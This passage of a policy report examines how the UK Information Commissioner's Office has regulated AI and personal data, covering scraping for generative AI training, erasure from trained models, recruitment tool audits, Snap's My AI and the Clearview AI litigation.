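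On necessity, the ICO initially accepted that most generative AI training probably needed the volume of data that scraping provides. Developers agreed, adding that large and varied datasets improve performance and help avoid bias. The creative industries replied that developers could license data from publishers instead, and the ICO received evidence that some publishers already collect personal data directly from people and license it transparently. In December it concluded that necessity was not settled, and that developers who scrape must explain why they cannot use another source.

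This brought the ICO closer to the creative industries' position, though it did not fully accept their argument. The existence of licensed data does not show that there is enough of it to train a large model, and the ICO considered the usefulness of synthetic data (artificial data that imitates real data) an open question. But developers must now compare scraping with the alternatives rather than just assert that it is unavoidable, and the ICO can ask to see the comparison.

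On the balancing test, the ICO regarded scraping for AI training as high-risk because it combines innovative technology with "invisible processing", which people do not know is happening. Someone who does not know that a company holds their old forum posts cannot ask to see or delete them. Civil society and creative respondents thought people's rights would usually prevail for this reason, whereas developers gave heavy weight to the benefits to society. The ICO added that developers should consider financial harm, such as a fashion model losing work to an AI-generated double.

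Respondents on all sides agreed that transparency was essential but disagreed about how much the law requires. A company that obtains personal data from a source other than the people concerned must normally inform them, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Developers and industry bodies relied on that exception and argued that a public notice was enough. Some thought the notice could describe the source simply as "publicly-accessible information". Civil society groups and the creative industries said such notices did not make the processing visible. One civil society organisation proposed a public registry of AI systems.

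The ICO mostly agreed with the critics. It said many developers were failing to meet even basic transparency duties, and that they would probably struggle to pass the balancing test if this left people unable to exercise their rights. It wanted developers to provide specific, accessible information about the personal data they had collected. Developers had also suggested technical safeguards and licences that restrict what customers do with a model, but the ICO received little verifiable evidence that the safeguards worked. It would accept licences only if developers could show that customers complied with them.

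Developers had the strongest motive to supply evidence that their safeguards worked and were best placed to collect it, but they did not supply it. A company may keep test results confidential, so the missing evidence does not prove that the safeguards fail. However, the law requires the controller to demonstrate compliance, so the lack of evidence counts against the developer.

Two objections to scraping remained. The creative industries argued that copying protected work without permission breaches copyright and therefore cannot be lawful under data protection law either. The ICO agreed that processing which breaks another law is also unlawful under data protection law, but said it could not decide whether a breach of copyright had occurred. The second objection concerned special category data, such as facts about people's health or religion. A large scrape will almost inevitably collect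 some, and civil society respondents found it hard to see how developers could meet any of the extra conditions for using it. The ICO said it was examining the matter.

Two years later, in October 2026, *Mind the gap*, a comparison of UK and EU expectations by the lawyer Jameson, observed that still none of those conditions fits model development neatly. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, has proposed a partial solution in draft guidelines, under which incidental collection might escape the strict prohibition if, among other conditions, it is unintentional and resembles the activity of a search engine. In 2024, however, the ICO had warned developers not to assume that court rulings on search engines would protect them. A search engine points people to existing pages and can delist them on request, while a generative model combines information into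 something new.

### Purpose, accuracy and the supply chain

The ICO treated developing a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, each of which a company must define and justify. Developers said they could not be specific about the purpose of development because customers might later use a model for almost anything. Respondents from civil society and the creative industries thought "developing a model" was too broad to be informative. Nearly everyone asked for examples of a sufficiently detailed purpose. The ICO kept its position and said it would consider adding examples to its guidance.

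The ICO wanted the standard of accuracy to depend on how a tool is used. A tool that suggests plots for novels can invent things, but one that answers questions about real people needs to be right much more often. A large developer objected that nobody could check every personal fact in a training set, and that keeping only verified facts would make models worse. The ICO accepted that checking has limits, but still expected developers to understand and disclose how accurate their data was. One law firm was concerned that developers would have less reason to reduce errors if they could comply by warning users about them.

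The fifth chapter covered who is responsible when one company builds a model and another uses it. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* gives the example of a chatbot that exchanges personal data with a travel booking website through a plug-in. Developers accepted that they were controllers while training a model, but most wanted to be treated as processors, which have lighter duties, once a customer deployed it. As in 2020, the ICO thought developers and customers were more likely to be joint controllers where customers have little influence over the model, for example when they can use it only through the developer's service. Before such customers use the model, the developer has already chosen its training data, design and safeguards.

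Some respondents argued that developers should count as processors even when they used a customer's data to improve their own models, because the customer would benefit too. The ICO disagreed. The ICO's position gave a clearer answer to the small firms that had complained about the 2020 guidance, though respondents again asked for more practical examples.

### Erasing personal data from a trained model

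A company can find and delete a customer's record on request, but a trained model has no equivalent record. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and information about one person may affect many of them. Deleting a page about that person from the training data does not reverse those adjustments.

Developers and industry bodies argued that retraining a model to remove the influence of someone's data was impractical or technically impossible. They wanted to handle erasure with output filters, which block certain information before it reaches the user. Civil society groups replied that a developer unable to respect people's rights was operating unlawfully and must retrain the model on compliant data. They also doubted the filters, because users can often get round them with carefully worded prompts (jailbreaking).

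The ICO said filters may not be enough because they do not remove the data from the model. Suppose a woman asks a developer to erase her home address. A filter could stop the chatbot from giving the address to an ordinary user, which may be the protection she cares about most. But someone might still obtain it by jailbreaking the chatbot or running a downloaded copy of the model without the filter. Machine unlearning would instead adjust the model's parameters to remove the influence of particular data, but the ICO noted that current techniques did not scale to large models.

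All this matters legally only if the model contains personal data. Some developers said their models did not "store" any. The ICO had held since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data, and added that generative models may embed training data in a retrievable form. It wanted more research into when this happens. According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), by October 2026 the ICO was pointing to growing reports that people could extract training data, which might include email signatures and passwords. Such reports undermine the blanket claim that models store no personal data, although they do not show that every model retains data about every person in its training set.

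Even where a model does contain someone's data, the right to erasure has exceptions. A developer relying on legitimate interests can refuse a request if it has an overriding reason to continue processing the data, but it must consider each request separately. A developer that says it cannot identify anyone in the data has to show that this is true and let the person supply details that might help identify them. The ICO wanted developers to have working procedures for handling requests, covering both the training data and any model that contains personal data, and said that processing without them may be unlawful. It did not say how a developer could build such a procedure for a large model, and the industry had sent it no clear evidence of one.

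### Meta and LinkedIn

While the consultation was running, two companies tested the ICO's position by moving to train generative AI on their own users' data. One was Meta, which planned to use posts from Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan for UK users in June 2024 at the ICO's request, then announced in September that it would go ahead with public content from adults. By then it had made it simpler for users to object and given them longer to do so.

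The ICO said that it had not given regulatory approval for the processing and that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate compliance. It promised to monitor what happened. This left the ICO free to act later if Meta broke the law. The weakness of this approach is that if the ICO found a breach after training, it could order Meta to stop, but removing the data from the finished model would be much harder than keeping it out.

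LinkedIn suspended AI training on UK members' data in September 2024, after the ICO raised concerns. About a year later, it told members that it would rely on legitimate interests to start using their data from November 2025 unless they opted out.

Both companies could notify their users and give them a way to refuse, which a scraper cannot easily do. But an opt-out requires users to act, and many ignore notices about privacy settings. It also does little to help someone without an account who appears in a friend's public photograph.

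The ICO counted these episodes as successes. Its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) attributes changes to generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta to the ICO's engagement, including pauses in processing until companies could meet their legal obligations. The ICO expects an estimated 18 million people to benefit, but that is the number of people in the UK who use AI, not the number whose data these companies stopped using or handled differently. The changes themselves are easier to verify. Meta and LinkedIn did pause processing for a time, and Meta's users got a better chance to object.

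### The foundation model programme

In 2025 the ICO moved from individual cases to a programme for supervising foundation model developers. It chose 11 companies by considering how likely each was to break the law, how much of the UK market it held and whether it trained on riskier kinds of data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Many businesses build on the same few models, so a change by one developer can affect far more people than a change by one of its customers.

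The regulator announced the results on 8 October 2026, a week after the Information Commission formally replaced the ICO, though it still used the old name. *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development* gives the full account. Ten companies had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The changes included clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

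Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products to explain its separate purposes for using personal data at each stage of developing a model. Anyone can check this change by reading the policy. Apple said it would update its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment to describe its purposes, safety measures and the filters it uses to exclude data. Both address the ICO's 2024 complaints about vague purposes and invisible processing.

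It is harder to tell whether the companies changed what they do with the data. In a performance report published in June 2026, the ICO (2026) said its engagement focused on developers' written responses to a request for information. Such responses can reveal a missing assessment or an unconvincing legal argument, but checking whether an exclusion filter removes medical records requires inspecting the data or testing the model. The announcement also combined completed changes with promises, and the regulator said it was still monitoring whether companies kept those promises. If a company breaks one, the ICO can impose a penalty only if it shows that the company also breached data protection law.

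The regulator also acknowledged that current training practices present "technical challenges" in complying with data protection law. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO was raising these limits of the law with the government. Ministers could change the law to fit the technology, or leave it alone and expect developers to change their methods. In 2024 the ICO insisted that data protection law contained no exemption for AI. Two years later it had not created one, but it was letting the largest developers continue while they worked on problems that neither they nor the regulator could yet solve.

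The eleventh company was Elon Musk's xAI. The ICO paused its supervisory work there after opening formal investigations in February 2026 into X.AI and X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs the social network X. Poireault reports that the investigations concern the use of personal data in relation to the chatbot Grok and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos. They were still under way in October.

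## Audits, investigations and enforcement

### How an AI audit works

In an audit, ICO staff check an organisation's account of how it uses personal data against its records and what its employees tell them. Most audits are consensual. In 2024, the ICO had issued 37 audit reports by October on AI and other subjects, 16 of them in criminal justice, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO launches audit framework to aid organisations' compliance*.

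ICO auditors work from a template for AI systems, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*. They first agree the scope with the organisation. They choose areas according to risk and adjust them depending on whether the organisation built the system, bought it or supplies it as a service. They then read policies, interview staff and inspect records, on site or remotely.

In each area, the auditors compare what they find with a list of control measures, such as a documented process for releasing new versions of the system. If a control is missing or weak, they describe the gap, recommend a remedy and rate its priority from low to urgent. An urgent recommendation addresses a clear and immediate risk to the organisation's ability to comply with the law. The organisation then says what it will do in response, and the ICO may later check the evidence.

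The key elements of this method do not include the ICO testing models itself, so an auditor can criticise a company's poor bias test without necessarily finding out what a good one would have shown. The ICO also warns in the template that an audit may miss problems and that readers should not compare one report with another.

### The recruitment audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent. It published the results in November 2024 without naming the companies. Some tools searched databases for people who might suit a vacancy. Others scored CVs, or assessed candidates through games, written answers and video interviews. The audits did not cover generative AI or tools that process biometric data, such as those that detect emotions in video interviews.

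*AI tools in recruitment* (ICO, 2024) reports that the auditors made 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97% in full and 3% in part. It is less clear how many they carried out. In its press release, the ICO (2024) said it had confirmed that the companies implemented its recommended actions, but in the full report it said only that it had followed up with certain companies where significant risks remained, and that these had "undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations.

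Several providers guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. Some used the guesses to check their tools for bias, and at least one let recruiters use them to filter candidates. A guess about someone's ethnicity is still special category data, but providers did not always treat it that way, and candidates often did not know that providers were making these guesses. The guesses were also too crude for checking bias, because they sorted people into broad groups such as "white", "black" and "Asian" and could not cover characteristics such as disability.

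Wrong guesses can hide bias. Many providers used the four-fifths rule, which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, a tool that selected 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women would fail, because the women's rate is 70% of the men's.

If the provider guesses gender from names, it might mislabel 20 men and 20 women, who are selected at the same rates as other men and women. The group it labels male then contains 80 men and 20 women, of whom the tool selected 47. The group it labels female contains 80 women and 20 men, of whom the tool selected 38. The second rate is 81% of the first, so the biased tool passes. The ICO told providers to collect accurate information from candidates instead, for example through an optional survey, as some already did.

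The auditors also found companies building large databases of potential candidates from job networking sites and social media. One promised to keep profiles for a year but restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely. Another did not tell people that it held their data, relying on an exception for cases where this would take disproportionate effort. Its claim was especially weak because it had their names and email addresses and could have emailed them. Developers of generative AI relied on the same exception in the ICO's 2024 consultation.

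Some providers wrongly described themselves as processors and tried to pass all responsibility to the employers using their tools. In one case, the provider's privacy policy directed candidates to the employer's policy, which directed them back to the provider's. Other companies had better practices, including one that trained a separate version of its tool for each employer, using only data from that employer's candidates, and collected no more than ten years of job history.

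The ICO reported most of its findings in terms such as "most", "several" and "a small number", so they cannot show how common each fault is across the industry. Providers that expect to do badly have a reason to refuse a voluntary audit, which could make the industry look better than it is. But the ICO also looks for signs of risk when choosing whom to approach, which could make it look worse. The audits do show that a company can have a data protection officer, written policies and a DPIA and still sell a tool with serious faults.

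### Automated decisions by employers

The audited providers had designed their tools to support human recruiters, not replace them. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 to find out how they used such tools. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions and that many of them did not realise it.

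The reason is largely the number of applications. The ICO's *Key findings* chapter gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each of the 9,900 unsuccessful applications, the work would take 825 hours, or more than 20 weeks. Setting a minimum score and reading only the applications above it takes much less time. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that an application below the threshold may be rejected before a recruiter can review it. Software then makes the decision about those applicants, even if a manager chooses carefully among the remaining candidates.

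Employers who thought people were making the hiring decisions had not put in place the legal safeguards for automated decisions. Many had ordinary procedures for challenging a hiring decision, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on. Many had not fully assessed whether their processing was fair, though a few regularly checked the results for bias. Many relied on consent or contract as their lawful basis, which the ICO thought unlikely to be suitable in most recruitment.

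The ICO does not count a simple yes-or-no screening question, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, as an automated decision. It reasons that the software only enforces a fixed rule and does not evaluate anything. This reasoning makes sense for a legal requirement but is less convincing when an employer uses the same kind of question for a debatable requirement, such as a particular qualification.

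In its 2025 strategy, the ICO promised to hold employers to account if they failed to respect people's rights. So far it has written to 16 organisations, which it did not name, that were probably making automated decisions, and they have committed to act on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). The ICO examined employers' processes but not what happened to applicants, so it could identify potential harms but not count the people who unfairly lost a chance of a job.

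### Snap's My AI

The ICO took a firmer approach to Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat. Snap launched a generative AI chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all users on 19 April (ICO, *Other decisions*, 2024). In June the ICO began investigating whether Snap had properly assessed the risks, including those to users aged 13 to 17.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap with a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out what the regulator intends to order and gives the company a chance to respond. The ICO had provisionally concluded that Snap's DPIA was inadequate and that Snap should have consulted it about the remaining high risks. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that a final order would have prevented the use of My AI.

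Snap replied in writing, continued talking to the ICO and rewrote its DPIA. In its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (21 May 2024), the ICO accepted the version that Snap had completed by 22 November 2023 and found that Snap had not broken the duty to consult. The ICO closed the case without ordering Snap to stop, but said it would continue to monitor My AI.

Stephen Almond, an executive director at the ICO, called the investigation into Snap's My AI "a warning shot for industry". The ICO wanted companies to assess and reduce the risks of generative AI before bringing a product to market. Snap had an acceptable data protection impact assessment about seven weeks after the preliminary notice, but by then My AI had been open to all users for seven months. Another company might conclude that it can launch first and fix its assessment if the ICO complains.

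### Facial recognition and other biometrics

The ICO has worked on facial recognition throughout the period. In October 2019 Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, published a formal opinion on police use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. She said data protection law protects everyone whose face the system scans, even if it finds no match and deletes the data immediately. Police therefore had to show that scanning was strictly necessary, and she called for a statutory code to govern their use of the technology.

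In June 2021 Denham published a second opinion, which covered shops and other organisations that use the technology in public places. The ICO had investigated several such projects, and none of the organisations could fully justify theirs. All of them stopped using the technology or dropped their plans to use it.

The ICO was even more sceptical of emotion analysis, which tries to infer people's feelings from signals such as facial movements and gaze. In October 2022 it warned that the technology was immature and might discriminate, and said it had not yet seen a system that met data protection requirements. In its 2026 recruitment work, the ICO found no employers using AI to detect emotions from biometric data. Some used it to predict candidates' personality from their language and tone of voice in video interviews, which raises similar doubts about whether the inferences are valid.

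In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to monitor attendance. The systems covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. The ICO said Serco had not shown why it needed biometric data when ID cards or fobs could record attendance, and that staff had no clear way to opt out. It gave the organisations three months to destroy any biometric data that they had no legal duty to keep. The case is a useful precedent for other employers because the ICO based its decision on whether the biometric data was necessary, so even perfectly accurate scanners would not have complied.

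In July 2024 the ICO issued a milder sanction, a reprimand, to Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had introduced facial recognition for canteen payments without first completing a DPIA. The school had asked parents to opt out if they objected, which does not amount to valid consent.

The ICO then began auditing police forces. In August 2025 it published a summary of its audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police. It found that trained staff in both forces oversaw the technology and that officers had to make a formal case for each live deployment. By March 2026 it had added summaries for Essex and Leicestershire. According to the ICO, its audit of West Yorkshire Police was then under way and one of Greater Manchester Police was due in April.

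Such an audit can show whether a force has sound procedures, but not whether the police should be scanning crowds. The ICO's research found that the public generally accepts police facial recognition if it is accurate and has appropriate safeguards. In February 2026 the ICO responded to a Home Office consultation on a new legal framework for the technology, more than six years after Denham asked for a code.

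### Clearview AI

The ICO's most important facial recognition case concerns Clearview AI, an American company. Clearview's software searches the public internet for pictures of faces, converts each face into a set of numbers and stores the results in a database of tens of billions of images. Clients, who work in national security or criminal law enforcement, upload a photograph and receive pictures with similar numbers, along with related data.

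After a joint investigation with Australia's regulator, the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. It also ordered the company to stop using publicly available data about UK residents and to delete what it held (Allnutt and Hunt, 2023, *Clearview successfully overturns £7.5 million ICO fine*). One of the ICO's complaints was that people who asked whether they were in the database had to supply more personal information, including photos. The ICO was concerned that this might deter people from objecting (SCL, *First-Tier Tribunal overturns fine of £7.5 million by ICO on Clearview AI*).

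Clearview has no presence in the UK, so it challenged the ICO's power to act. The UK GDPR covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. But the original EU regulation excluded activities outside the scope of EU law, and the UK version kept that limit.

On 17 October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview. According to IAPP's *UK First-tier Tribunal overturns ICO enforcement action against Clearview AI*, the tribunal did not think Clearview itself was monitoring anyone, but accepted that its processing was related to monitoring by its clients. Clearview still won because those clients were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, which the tribunal thought took the processing outside the regulation. The tribunal did not consider whether Clearview had otherwise broken the law (Clifford Chance, *First-tier Tribunal dismisses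 UK ICO's Clearview enforcement and monetary penalty notices*, 2023).

The ICO appealed, and the Upper Tribunal reversed the result on 6 October 2025. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) gives its reasoning on three points:

- **State activities.** The exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control for themselves. It does not protect a private company because its clients are foreign states.
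- **Monitoring.** A company can monitor behaviour by automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone can later use it to profile people. No human has to be watching.
- **Other people's monitoring.** The law also covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring by somebody else, such as its clients.

The second point could matter to other companies that scrape personal data. A foreign firm that compiles searchable profiles of people in the UK might be monitoring them even before it has a customer. A developer who scrapes web pages to train a language model is less obviously profiling anyone. But if that developer offers its chatbot to people in the UK, the UK GDPR applies on the separate ground that it is offering them a service.

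The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and argues that having to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

According to Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator in the Clearview AI case, the Court of Appeal must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The charity says Clearview loses if the court finds that it monitors people itself, because it does not claim any exemption for that monitoring.

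The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. If the regulator wins, the case will go back to the First-tier Tribunal, which must decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. More than four years after the fine, no tribunal has decided whether Clearview's database broke UK data protection law.

### Does the ICO enforce enough?

Critics say the ICO is too reluctant to use its powers, as lawyers at AWO argued in 2023. In November 2025, dozens of campaign groups, lawyers and academics asked MPs to investigate what they saw as a collapse in enforcement. They were reacting to the ICO's decision not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence over a leak of data about Afghans seeking to move to the UK. That case did not involve AI, but the ICO also supervises the AI systems that government departments use.

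In June 2022 John Edwards said the ICO would fine public bodies less often and reprimand them more often, because a fine takes money from public services and can hurt the people already harmed by the breach. This is a good argument against fining a school like Chelmer Valley, but it does not explain why the ICO should avoid enforcement notices, which can stop unlawful processing without taking any money.

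The ICO can cite speed as an advantage of working with companies. Snap produced an acceptable DPIA within seven weeks of the preliminary notice, and the recruitment providers agreed to hundreds of changes without litigation, while Clearview has contested its fine and deletion order for more than four years. A regulator with limited staff can also reach many more companies through audits than through cases like Clearview's.

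But Snap was responding to a threat to its product, so its case is also evidence for using formal powers. Companies have less reason to cooperate if they think the ICO is unlikely to carry out such a threat. Keeping the audited suppliers anonymous weakens the pressure further. Employers can learn from the 2024 audit report what to ask a supplier, and the ICO published a list of questions for that purpose, but they cannot find out which suppliers guessed candidates' ethnicity.

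Clearview's £7.5 million fine is the only one in the cases described here. So few fines could mean that the ICO persuades companies to comply, or that it misses or tolerates breaches. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often AI systems break data protection law, which audits of volunteers and a few investigations cannot measure. Audits of randomly chosen organisations would give a better estimate, and the ICO could use its compulsory powers if any refused.
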